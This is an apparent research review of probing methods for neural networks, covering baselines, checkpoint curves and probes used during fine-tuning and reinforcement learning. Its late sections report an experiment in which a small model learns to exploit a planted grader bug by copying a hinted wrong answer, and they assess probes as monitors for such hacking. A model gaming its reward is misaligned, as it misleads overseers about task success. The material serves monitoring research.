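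The researchers also tested 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Only anaphor agreement, which covers pairs such as "himself" and "herself", gave a significant correlation. A better model might have richer activations in general, which would raise both scores without any direct link between them. To check for this, they trained a control probe to predict how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older list of word vectors that ignores context, using only pairs with the same part of speech. This probe has nothing to do with sentence structure, yet it significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP's test of irregular word forms. One significant correlation out of 13 is therefore weak evidence that the models rely on the syntax the probe finds.

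Agarwal and colleagues then looked at single sentences. For some difficult pairs, one grammatical link, such as the link from a verb to its subject, seems to decide the answer. In three of the four test sets they examined, the probe and most models disagreed on 40% to 60% of items, meaning one was right and the other wrong. Unrelated errors could produce that much disagreement. If the probe finds the link half the time and its errors are unrelated to the model's, the two will disagree on 50% of items whatever the model's accuracy.

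These results are good evidence that a syntax probe can't replace a test of the model's grammar, but they don't show that the two are unrelated. The models' BLiMP scores lay close together, so there was little variation to predict, and 32 models is a small sample. The reported slope and p-value imply a 95% interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30, so a 10-point rise in the probe score could go with a rise of up to 3 points in accuracy. The probe score also covers the whole sentence structure, while many BLiMP pairs depend on one or two words.

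### Adding a probe to the model's confidence

One test for hidden knowledge is to predict whether the model is right from its confidence alone, then check whether adding an internal signal improves the prediction. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows that the prediction can improve even when the signal adds no new information.

Suppose a model's output score O is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. The model is right 50% of the time when O is 0, and 73% of the time when O is −1 or 1. A linear probe whose only input is O can do no better than predict 65% every time, because its prediction has to rise or fall steadily from −1 to 1. With a second input, R = O², the probe can separate 0 from the other two values, and its cross-entropy falls from 0.930 to 0.893 bits, even though R can be computed from O and so contains no new information.

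Liang and colleagues also measured how often such false gains occur in image classifiers. Their internal signals were the numbers that control how information flows through the network, such as the weights that decide which sub-network handles an input. They kept the real outputs and internal signals but replaced the right/wrong labels with simulated ones that depended only on the model's confidence, so the internal signals could not add any information. A probe with a hidden layer still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe showed none. Comparing the internal signals with a control in which they were shuffled among the images also produced hundreds of false gains.

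The false gains came from an ordinary software setting. The probe's training stopped early and kept the version with the best validation accuracy, but the researchers compared the probes by log loss, which is cross-entropy in different units. On average, this kept the confidence-only probe from epoch 18 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when log loss would have chosen epoch 56, so the confidence-only probe was undertrained. When the researchers chose versions from the same training runs by log loss, false gains fell from 50 out of 120 to none.

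The corrected comparison wasn't very sensitive. When Liang and colleagues planted a weak real signal of about 0.007 bits, the comparison missed it in all 20 attempts in both settings tested. A permutation test that reassigns the internal signals among images while preserving their estimated relation to the outputs detected the planted signal in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other, with at most one false alarm in 20 when there was no signal. Researchers who claim that a probe adds information should therefore test their whole procedure on data with no signal and on data with a known signal.

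### Should a network pass before anyone probes it?

*Before the Choice* requires a model to show competence before it is probed, because a failed probe is hard to interpret when the model's choices are close to random. However, a strict gate also excludes items that could reveal knowledge the model has but doesn't express. The paper's 70% threshold would have ruled out probing Qwen3-0.6B, and that model's threshold problem might have gone unnoticed.

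*Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some internal function ranks answers more accurately than any function of the model's output probabilities. In three language models, a classifier that read the activations beat popular scoring methods based on those probabilities by an average relative margin of 40%. A misplaced threshold can't explain this, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. But the definition requires beating every possible function of the output probabilities, and an experiment can only test some of them.

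*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe only on trials where the model had chosen the wrong value out of about 50 candidates. In one setting, the probe recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the value is present but not used. They caution that selecting errors may change how evenly the correct values are distributed, which would change the chance rate.

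*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined why probes for truthfulness often beat a model's own answers, and found that in many cases the probe was only better calibrated on uncertain answers, rather than giving more answers that were both confident and correct. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) found that probes on models that process images and text identified which items belonged to the correct solution better than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The paper explicitly declines to conclude that the model had solved the task internally, and uses interventions to investigate further.

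I think, in short, that both camps are right about different claims.

 

Before probing a network to learn where or how it computes something, researchers should check that it does the task reliably. A claim that a network contains answers it doesn't output has to be tested on items the network gets wrong, because only those items can provide evidence for it. Such a claim also needs stronger comparisons: the model's output scores with a fitted threshold, a text baseline, and test items of a kind the probe hasn't seen.

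Villuri and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B wrote its own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations. Even in the yes-or-no version, a probe on Qwen3-0.6B reached 0.962 with the premises in the input and 0.817 without them, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded.

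They also built a task in which the model couldn't rely on plausibility. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges whether a given pair of coordinates is its final position. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so the model can't identify them from the coordinates alone. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "yes" every time. On paths of four to six moves, its output scores had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little hidden knowledge to find. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. The probe recovered information on these shorter paths that the output scores didn't reflect, even though the model would have failed the gate on both versions of the task.

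## Observing saved checkpoints during pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints from many points in a language model's training. Researchers can train the same kind of probe on each one and plot its accuracy against the training step. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, calls probes a natural choice for this work because they can be applied at any layer and any checkpoint. Researchers usually want to know when a network starts to carry certain information, and whether it does so before the information shows in its outputs.

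A fault in the set-up can make this curve climb, or hide a real rise by pushing every score close to 100%.

### Right characters and right answers

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as adding, copying and sorting. The networks write their answers one character at a time. For each task, Billa took the last checkpoint before a network got at least half of its answers right, and trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the next character of the correct answer. The probes did well on all eight tasks. Billa concludes that the activations contain the answers before the networks can produce them.

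In this comparison, the network gets credit only if every character of its answer is right, while the probe gets credit for each correct character. A probe that is right on 75% of characters, with independent errors, would get a three-digit sum completely right 42% of the time (0.75³). The smallest network got 43% of its sums completely right, so for addition there may be no gap between the network and the probe.

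Billa points out that the scores measure different things but doesn't convert one into the other. The fourth column below shows this conversion for the smallest network at the middle difficulty level.

| Task | Characters per answer | Probe, per character | Whole answers right, if errors are independent | Network, whole answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 2–3 | 75% | 42–56% | 43% |
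| Multiplication | up to 3 | 76% | 44% or more | 44% |
| Remainders | 1–2 | 79% | 62–79% | 46% |
| Copying | 5 | 81% | 35% | 0% |
| Reversing | 5 | 83% | 39% | 2% |
| Sorting | 5 | 98% | 90% | 34% |

The conversion can account for addition and multiplication in this network, but not for the other four tasks. A network that got 80% of characters right could fail to copy any five-digit string correctly only if it made exactly one mistake in each, which would be unusual. In some larger networks, the conversion doesn't fully account for addition either. In the one with 7.4 million parameters, the probe's 80% accuracy per character converts to at least 51% of whole sums, but the network got 29%.

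A fairer comparison would use the network's own highest-scoring character at each position where the probe makes a prediction. The probe and the network would then have the same task and unit, and the comparison would not depend on assuming that errors are independent.

It is also too strong to say that the network can't yet do the task at any of these checkpoints. A network that gets 43% of two-digit sums exactly right has learned a lot about addition, because guessing would almost never give the right sum.

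### Spelling ODD and EVEN

In Billa's parity task, the network reads a row of binary digits and writes ODD or EVEN. The paper describes probes at the "answer positions" and a vocabulary of single characters, which implies that each letter is a separate prediction, though Billa doesn't say so directly.

If so, most of the predictions are easy. Once the network has read the O of a correct answer, the next two letters must both be D, and after an initial E, the next three must be V, E and N. Only the first letter depends on the binary digits. ODD and EVEN have seven letters between them, so a probe that guesses the first letter and gets the rest right will make one mistake in seven letters on average, and score 6/7, or about 86%.

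Billa reports 87% for the smallest network. The paper doesn't give the 86% baseline, but if the letters do count separately, it is the right comparison, and 87% is no evidence that the network has made progress on parity. The 7.4-million-parameter network provides better support for Billa. Its probe scored 94%, which would require getting the first letter right about 79% of the time.

Probing the network at step 0, when its weights are still random, would catch this sort of problem without anyone working out the baseline by hand. Billa's results include one such measurement, apparently by accident. In another task, the network compares two numbers and writes LESS, EQUAL or GREATER. The 25-million-parameter network first passed the 50% mark at step 100. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps at this stage, so the previous checkpoint was step 0. The untrained network got 0% of the answers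 right, but the probe scored 97%, as high as it did for any other size.

Billa attributes such high starting scores to the probe's own ability to learn the task from the input. That seems right, but the probe could also be learning copying or sorting this way, and the paper gives no step-0 scores for those tasks. Billa ran the probes on every checkpoint of the five smaller networks, so those scores should already exist. Until they are public, the results for copying, reversing and sorting are only suggestive.

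### Accuracy that stops moving

A step-0 score helps interpret the low end of a probe's accuracy curve, but the high end can be uninformative too. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed OLMo-2 1B, a language model with public checkpoints, every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The probes distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones that differed in a single word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted". Their accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, was 59% at step 0, 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. The curve therefore gives little indication of whether the network was still changing over the last 32,000 steps.

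Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found that probe accuracy reached its ceiling even earlier in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. For each of 164 elements of Python, Wilam tested whether a linear probe could distinguish real uses, such as a "for" that starts a loop, from the same word in a comment, a string or another role. The median accuracy was 65.3% on the untrained network and 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. At the end of training, about two trillion tokens later, it was 99.9%. Probes with shuffled labels scored 50%.

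The controls pass here. The untrained network scores far below the trained one, and with shuffled labels the probe scores at chance. But nearly all the change happened before the first trained checkpoint, so the curve doesn't give an order for the 164 elements or show anything about later training.

Other measurements did change. Wilam identified the neurons that responded most strongly to each Python element and set them to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss more than removing the same number of random neurons did, by a median of 0.06 nats at the first trained checkpoint and 0.40 nats at the end of pretraining (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The test covered only 16 elements, at positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token, and the neurons may have differed between checkpoints. Still, the network seems to have become much more dependent on such neurons while the probe's accuracy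 stayed flat.

A simple response to saturation is to give the probe a harder task. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs of sentences that share a main verb but differ in a milder word, as in lying to parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. The pairs follow four patterns. A probe trained on three patterns and tested on the fourth scored 55% at step 0, 67% at step 2,000 and about 82% from step 9,000 onwards. On the fully trained model it scored 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for a classifier given only the words.

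Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model reads moral meaning from context. I'd want one more control before accepting that.

A word-count classifier learns nothing about words it hasn't seen, but a network's embeddings can place "protect", "safe" and "innocent" close together because all three are pleasant words. In six of the eight sample pairs in the paper, the moral version has the more pleasant word. A probe could therefore transfer between patterns by detecting how pleasant individual words are. Probing the word embeddings alone would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

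### How much noise a probe can withstand

Reblitz-Richardson's main proposal is to report, alongside accuracy, a second measure that isn't capped at 100%. The procedure is to train a probe on ordinary activations, then add increasing random noise to the test activations until accuracy falls below 60%. The noise level at that point is the critical noise, and a low value means the representation is fragile.

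For a linear probe, the critical noise depends on how far the test examples lie from the decision boundary. Suppose every example lies on the correct side at a distance m, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. An example stays on the correct side with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This falls to 60% when m/σ is about 0.25, so the critical noise is about 4m. Two layers can both score 100% but have very different values of m, and therefore very different critical noise.

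The same formula shows why critical noise is a flawed measure of robustness. If a layer's activations all double in size, m and the critical noise double too, but the probe's predictions don't change. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of an activation value (its root mean square) grows with depth, from 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 1 is therefore about eight times the typical activation in an early layer, but only about equal to it in a late one. At step 36,000, the late layers' critical noise was 7.1 times that of the early layers, which made them look much more robust.

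Reblitz-Richardson found this problem and corrected for it by rescaling each layer's activations to the same typical size at every checkpoint, then retraining the probes. The ratio between late and early layers fell to about 2, and the change over training mostly disappeared. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 without the correction and rose from 13.8 to 15.0 with it. The new measure was supposed to reveal what accuracy misses on the pretraining checkpoints, but the corrected version shows little more than accuracy does.

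The paper recommends the correction for comparisons between layers but considers uncorrected noise safe for comparing one layer across checkpoints. Its results contradict the second claim. Both averages cover the same 16 layers, and the decline disappeared only after rescaling at each checkpoint, so activation size must have changed within layers during training. Wilam had a similar problem. For most Python elements, the response shrank in raw units but grew relative to each neuron's ordinary variation, because that variation had shrunk. Researchers should therefore correct for scale across checkpoints too.

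The best remaining evidence for the measure comes from a small fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the step-1,000 model on different texts, and probes on all three reached 74% or 75% accuracy. The copy trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" had a corrected critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the two trained on ordinary prose. The difference between the repeated-statement copy and the one trained on stories has a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.91, so it is barely distinguishable from zero.

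Several controls are still missing. Rescaling makes activations equal in size across layers, but noise that is equal in every direction still does different damage to activations that vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson says that testing for this would require noise matched to each layer's own pattern of variation, but didn't run that test. The paper also describes three checks on the original moral-word probe without running them: testing on words kept out of training, testing on paraphrases, and breaking the link between surface features and labels. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the harder sentence pairs make most of these checks unnecessary, but those pairs test a different probe on different sentences, so they can't show what the original probe detects.

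### Six pairs and a stricter baseline

Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a different ability during Pythia's training. Each prompt in their main test lists six entities, each paired with a task word, followed by some distracting words. The network must then give the task word for one of the entities. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the network can't rely on memorised facts. Its answer counts as correct if the right word scores highest among 25 candidates.

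Random guessing among 25 words would score 4%. But a probe could learn to detect which six words are in the prompt but not which entity each belongs to, and guessing among those six would score 1/6, or about 17%. Ravulapalli and Chadha use this stricter figure as their main baseline. At the last layer of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the probe's final accuracy is 9.6 times the 4% baseline, but only 2.3 times the 17% baseline.

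In another test, four code models processed Python programs, and a probe on each predicted the final value of a variable. Three of the probes scored 2.8 to 3.7 times the loose baseline. All four scored 0.9 to 1.2 times the strict baseline, so there was no good evidence that they detected anything beyond which values appear in the program.

With the probe fixed at a middle layer, accuracy on the pairs rose during training to between 65% and 71% in the Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. It stayed near 17% in the two smallest models.

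### Choosing a layer at every checkpoint

Fixing the layer matters because luck inflates the best score among many layers, by an amount that changes during training. In Reblitz-Richardson's results, for example, the best of the untrained model's 16 layers scored between 62.5% and 75% on each of six test sets of 16 sentences. Later in training, when many layers do well, luck adds less to the best score. Choosing the layer by test accuracy therefore tends to raise the start of the curve more than the end, which makes the model appear to learn less than it did.

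Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded an older plot that had this fault. Choosing the layer on separate validation data removes the inflation, but the curve may still jump between layers, mixing changes in how readable the information is with changes in where it is most readable. Using a single fixed layer can understate progress. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the gap between the best layer and the last one widened throughout training, to 32 percentage points, so a study of the last layer alone would have found much less progress.

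The choice of "best" layer is often not very stable either. Wilam found that leaving out the last layer changed which layer responded most strongly for 41% of the Python elements. It is safest to publish every layer's score at every checkpoint, and to base the main claim on a layer chosen once, using data kept out of the final test.

### Different errors at different checkpoints

Ravulapalli and Chadha were most interested in the items the network got wrong and the probe got right. They counted these at four checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with 400 items at each. They also noted whether the network gave the correct word a probability of at least 1/6 among the six words in the prompt.

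| Training step | Network errors | Probe right, probability below 1/6 | Probe right, probability at least 1/6 | Share of errors with probe right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 330 | 64 | 11 | 23% |
| 8,000 | 321 | 64 | 10 | 23% |
| 32,000 | 306 | 134 | 22 | 51% |
| 143,000 | 272 | 147 | 78 | 83% |

The last column rises steeply, while the network's own accuracy rises only from 17.5% to 32%. By the end, the network gives the correct word a fairly high probability in about a third of the cases that it gets wrong and the probe gets right. In the other cases, the output scores may still contain the answer, as in the earlier example of a network that always answered 0.

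The percentages come from different sets of errors. At step 1,000 the network is close to guessing, so its errors are nearly a random sample of items. The errors that remain at step 143,000 are probably on harder items. If those items are also harder for the probe, the change in items lowers the later percentages in the last column, and the true rise is larger than the table shows. But the probe's layer was also chosen separately at each checkpoint, which has a less predictable effect.

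Following the same prompts through training would settle part of this. If the 400 prompts were the same each time, at least 202 must have been wrong at both the first and the last checkpoint, and the researchers could compare the probe on those alone. But the saved files don't identify the prompts, so the researchers can't make this comparison, though an item number in each row would have let them.

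They compared two decoders, one reading the final activation and the other the 25 output scores, and tested both on a new prompt format. On the errors at step 1,000, the score decoder's log loss was 1.81 lower. At step 143,000 the difference was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.162 to 0.179, so neither decoder had a detectable advantage.

This late result is weaker than it looks because both decoders were close to the 17% baseline on the late errors. The activation decoder was right on 14.0% of them and the score decoder on 18.1%. If neither decoder works, they will tie whether or not the activation contains more information. Ravulapalli and Chadha list the change of format and the small training set of 20 examples per word as limitations. A useful repeat would need a decoder that clearly beats the baseline on the new format.

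### Steering towards the right word

The researchers also tried to repair the network's errors at different checkpoints. They took the activation, added a vector pointing away from the word the network had chosen and towards a target word, and then ran the remaining layers. The vector was half as long as the activation. In one version, the target was the correct word (the "oracle" target), and in another it was the word the probe had decoded. A third version used a random direction of the same length.

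| Model and step | Errors | Repaired, oracle target | Repaired, probe target | Repaired, random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4B, step 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.4B, step 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 1.4B, step 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| 6.9B, step 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| 6.9B, step 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| 6.9B, step 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

Steering with the oracle target gives the network the answer, so a repair shows only that the later layers respond to steering in that direction, not that the network already had the answer. In the smaller model, those layers responded strongly by step 8,000, long before steering with the probe's target worked well.

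Repairs with the probe's target could increase because the probe names the right word more often or because the network responds more to steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha say they can't separate the two from their totals, because the files don't record which targets were right. But the totals do limit how often the probe could have been right. When the probe names the correct word, steering toward its target is the same as steering toward the oracle target, so the results can differ only on errors where the probe was wrong. At step 8,000 of the smaller model, the oracle target repaired 183 more of the 298 errors than the probe's target did, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 183 of them and right on at most 39%.

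By step 143,000, steering with the probe's target repaired 174 of 271 errors, or 64%. Steering towards a wrong word should seldom produce the right one, and random directions repaired only 21 errors. The probe must therefore have been right on well over 39% of the errors by then, and better targets probably explain much of the increase in this model. In the larger model, repairs with the oracle target also rose from 46% to 87% between the same two steps, so the network's response to steering changed too.

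Counting only the errors that steering corrects ignores the correct answers it makes wrong. Over all items, steering with the probe's target lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000 and raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at step 143,000.

### Old probes and missing files

A researcher can also fit a probe once and apply it unchanged to later checkpoints. This frozen probe may fail because the network has lost the information or now represents it differently. A probe refit at each checkpoint can adapt to a new representation.

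Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a frozen probe with a refit one on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model during later training on coding tasks. The frozen probe fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, and the refit probe from 86.4% to 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest of the drop may reflect lost information or a form of encoding that a linear probe reads less well. Another refit probe on the same series showed no clear trend, so even the smaller decline is uncertain. A frozen probe used as an alarm needs retesting after each model update.

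They had to leave out or discount several other results:

- The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia had duplicate weights under different checkpoint names. Probing the same weights twice makes a curve look flat, and comparing a checksum of each file would catch it.
- Results for three OLMo-2 models survive only as summary rows. Two of the three show rising probe accuracy, but the program that produced them is missing, so nobody can check how it chose the layer or built the prompts.
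- Some scripts and saved files behind the new analyses are not yet public.

The paper is unusually open about these gaps. They still mean that the evidence for a rise during pretraining rests mainly on Pythia.

### Dating an onset

Researchers often reduce a curve to a single step at which an ability "emerges", but that step depends on the threshold they choose. Billa counts a task as learned from the first of three checkpoints in a row with at least 50% accuracy. That threshold is sensible for addition, but 50% is chance accuracy for parity. A network that writes ODD or EVEN at random has roughly an even chance of scoring at least 50% at each checkpoint. If the results at successive checkpoints were independent, it would take 14 checkpoints on average to do so three times in a row, or 1,400 steps at Billa's early spacing. The reported steps for parity range from 300 to 3,700.

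The task of comparing numbers has the same problem. A network that always writes LESS is right on about 45% of one-digit pairs and 49% of two-digit pairs, which are less often equal. In five of the six networks, Billa finds that the two-digit version was learned before the easier one-digit version. The simplest explanation is that the networks had learned to repeat one answer. Billa's main conclusions concern addition, multiplication and remainders, where guessing is right much less than 50% of the time.

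Those conclusions have a different weakness. Billa reports that the activations collapse into a few dimensions and recover before a network learns any of the hard tasks. The collapse happens within about the first 1,000 steps, and the hard tasks take at least 2,600 at the middle level of difficulty. Anything that happens early in training would also come before the hard tasks are learned, including the end of learning-rate warm-up at step 1,000. Among the hard tasks, the depth of the collapse didn't predict which one a network would learn first.

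Thresholds can also make differences between datasets look like an order of learning. Reblitz-Richardson defines onset as the first checkpoint where average accuracy reaches 70%.

| Probe | Word-only classifier | Onset step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral words | 86% | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative opinion | 80% | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning in context | 63% | 5,000 |
| Grammatical word order and agreement | 59% | 6,000 |

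The easier a dataset is for the word-only classifier, the earlier its onset. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the order may reflect this alone.

Changing the score can also change the date. Billa found that the average log-probability of the correct answer passed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. When log-probability passed that halfway point, accuracy was usually between 0% and 15%. Kendiukhov describes a wider dispute about whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of score. Some researchers report smooth progress on continuous measures, while others still find jumps. Plotting accuracy and log-probability together, with several thresholds, shows readers how much the date depends on these choices.

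The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely a change can be dated. Kendiukhov reports that Olsson and colleagues found an abrupt improvement in how well language models use earlier text, at around 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. OpenCoder's first trained checkpoint comes at 4.2 billion tokens, so most or all of such a change could happen before it. A change first seen at that checkpoint could have started at any point in the first 1,000 steps.

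Ravulapalli and Chadha met the same limit when they tested whether the probe's score starts to rise before the network's own accuracy. They reanalysed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia with separate code, using one fixed layer and every public checkpoint. They found no clear difference between the two onsets, which were an estimated factor of 1.15 apart in training steps (95% interval 0.79 to 1.63). The probe had already passed its baseline at the first checkpoint, so its true onset could be earlier. The probe's accuracy did rise faster than the network's and ended higher, at 97% compared with 61%.

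Most of these curves also come from a single training run, and another run with different initial random weights could give different dates. Billa trained each network three times, and the dates for hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps. Reblitz-Richardson varied the data split and the probe's initialisation on one trained model, and the onset for moral meaning in context ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000. That 3,000-step spread is much larger than the 1,000-step gap between this onset and the one for grammar.

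## Probing during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Probing a saved checkpoint doesn't change it, but probing during training can disturb the run, because the probe shares random numbers, settings and sometimes data with it. This can happen during fine-tuning, which continues training a finished network on a smaller dataset, and during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The network's text therefore changes as it learns, so a probe tested on that text gets different examples at every step.

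### Measuring without disturbing the run

The simplest protection is to probe a saved copy of the network. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends measuring once per checkpoint how activations have moved, and checking every 25 to 50 steps for general drift from the base model. Saving copies this frequently takes a lot of storage, so a researcher may prefer to probe the live network. Four faults can then spoil the run or the measurement.

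Networks that use dropout or batch normalisation behave differently in training mode. If the probing code leaves the network in that mode, dropout adds noise to the activations and the probe's examples alter the running averages that batch normalisation keeps. If the code switches to evaluation mode and never switches back, the rest of the run trains without dropout. The code should record the current mode, switch to evaluation mode, and restore the original mode even if the probe crashes.

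The probe can also change the training data by using up random numbers, because shuffling its examples takes numbers from the generator that picks the next training batch. Two runs that should differ in only one setting then differ in their data too, though this doesn't favour any particular result. In reinforcement learning, the network's sampled answers will also change. The probe needs its own generator, or the code has to save and restore the state of every generator the training uses.

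A more serious fault can occur when the probe reads live activations. The gradient of its error, which training uses to adjust weights, can flow back into the network, and training then changes the network to make the probe's task easier. In the toy case, this would push the network to represent the running total in a form the probe can read, and the probe's accuracy would rise for that reason alone. The researcher should detach the activations, which blocks the gradient, and confirm that training the probe leaves the network's gradients unchanged. A probe deliberately used as a training signal can stop tracking the property it was fitted to detect, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports, so the researcher also needs a separate measure held out of training.

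Probe items can end up in the training data. For example, the code might save the network's answers to the probe's questions in the same folder as its other answers, and a later round of training might draw on that folder. The probe's files should have a separate folder, and the code should check every training batch for the fingerprints of probe items. Exact fingerprints miss reworded copies, so it also helps to search for long phrases that the training data shares with the probe items.

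A short test catches most of these faults. The researcher starts two runs from the same seed, one with the probe and one without, and compares their losses. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding can make even identical runs differ. The researcher therefore also does a few more runs without the probe to measure this variation. Suppose the losses after 200 steps are 1.8431, 1.8434 and 1.8432 without the probe. A loss of 1.8433 with the probe is within this variation, but 1.8510 means the probe has changed something.

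All runs should use the same type of GPU. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that a language model's scores differed by up to 0.10 nats per item between two GPU types, although the two sets of scores correlated almost perfectly.

The test can fail only if training continues after at least one probe run. Deliberately omitting the gradient barrier is also useful for checking whether the losses separate. The test won't detect probe items that enter the data in a later round.

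### When the network writes the examples

Suppose a language model solves arithmetic problems, and at each checkpoint a researcher refits a probe to predict whether each answer is right. At step 0, the probe is correct on 70% of long answers and 90% of short ones. At step 500, it is correct on 76% and 92%. Meanwhile, the share of long answers falls from 80% to 20%. The researcher also keeps a fixed set of texts, half of them long.

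| Invented probe accuracies | Texts written at step 0 | Texts written at step 500 | Fixed set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network at step 0 | 74.0% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Network at step 500 | 79.2% | 88.8% | 84.0% |

Accuracy rises by 14.8 points, from 74.0% to 88.8%, when probing only fresh samples, but by 4 points on the fixed set. Most of the apparent progress comes from the shorter answers, and the probe would have gained 12 points on the new texts even with the network's weights unchanged.

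The table is easy to fill in because a network can process text that it didn't write. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies this idea to two versions of OLMo 2. The later version had undergone preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and it complied with some harmful requests that the earlier one refused. The researchers ran both versions' responses through the earlier version, so any difference in the activations had to come from the text. They used that difference to rank 378,000 training pairs. Removing the top 30,000 and retraining cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%, which is good evidence that the difference identified relevant data.

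A fixed set can also become outdated. By step 500 the network rarely writes long answers, so its activations on the old texts may be a poor guide to how it now works. It is best to report both scores and to add new texts to the fixed set as a separate group, keeping the old ones.

The mix of labels also changes during training. Suppose a probe catches 90% of cheating answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 5% of answers are cheating, only 32% of its flags are correct. If 95% are cheating, 99% of its flags are correct, even though the probe and its ability to separate the two kinds of answer haven't changed. A probe that is refit at each checkpoint also learns from different mixes, such as 50 cheating answers per 1,000 at one step and 950 at another. Drawing the same number of each kind at every checkpoint removes this difference.

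A model's style can drift quickly during reinforcement learning. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher used it to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, on arithmetic. In the first run, the model often gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't affect the reward. Its answers grew shorter and its accuracy fell from 31% to 16%. Anyone testing a probe on fresh answers from this run would have been testing it on very different text by the end.

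### A hack that anyone could read

The same researcher then tested whether probes could give early warning of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. The grading program had a planted bug that made it accept one wrong answer, the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never found the bug. The researcher printed the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, showed an example of copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model's true accuracy fell from 64% to 0%, and it copied the hint every time. Checking only every 25 steps could have missed the whole change.

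The researcher labelled a batch of the model's answers as hacked or honest, then trained linear probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

| Detector | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Probe on the written answer, best layer | AUROC 0.998 |
| Size of the answer | AUROC 0.98 |
| Model's own output probability | AUROC 0.91 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | AUROC 0.54 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | AUROC 0.565 |
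| Checking whether the answer equals the hint | 100% correct |

The shuffled labels rule out a probe that merely memorised its examples, but the last row shows that the probe was unnecessary, because a one-line comparison of two numbers did at least as well without using any activations. The probe was also at chance before the model began to write, when it would have been most useful. The researcher concludes that the model decides to copy only while writing. That is possible, but a linear probe at chance can't establish it, and when a model copies nearly every time, there is little variation between prompts to predict.

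In a second version, answers needed at least four lines of working to earn the reward, so just copying the hint no longer worked. The researcher hoped the model would learn to write fake working that ended in the hint, but the hack rate stayed at zero apart from one brief rise to 6%, and true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes sometimes, and this model apparently never wrote convincing fake working.

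These were single runs of one small model on one task, so probes might still help with better-hidden hacks. But the results are a strong reason to try the simple check first, especially when a program can recompute the right answer.

### How long an old probe lasts

Reusing an old probe during training avoids the need for new labels, or at least new activations, to refit it. Whether the old probe still works seems to depend heavily on the training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a network still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and that rotating the activations back reversed only about half of the drop. By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes kept working after distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs.

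Small changes to the weights can produce large changes in activations. In the arithmetic experiment, reinforcement learning changed the weights by about 0.03%, but last-layer activations on identical text changed by about 25%. Random weight changes of the same size changed activations in the deep layers roughly 100 times less.

If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation, every score from a linear probe with direction w changes by w·δ. Suppose grammatical sentences scored about 2 and ungrammatical ones about −2, with the threshold at 0. A shift of −3 moves these scores to about −1 and −5, so the probe now classifies nearly every sentence as ungrammatical, even though its AUROC is unchanged.

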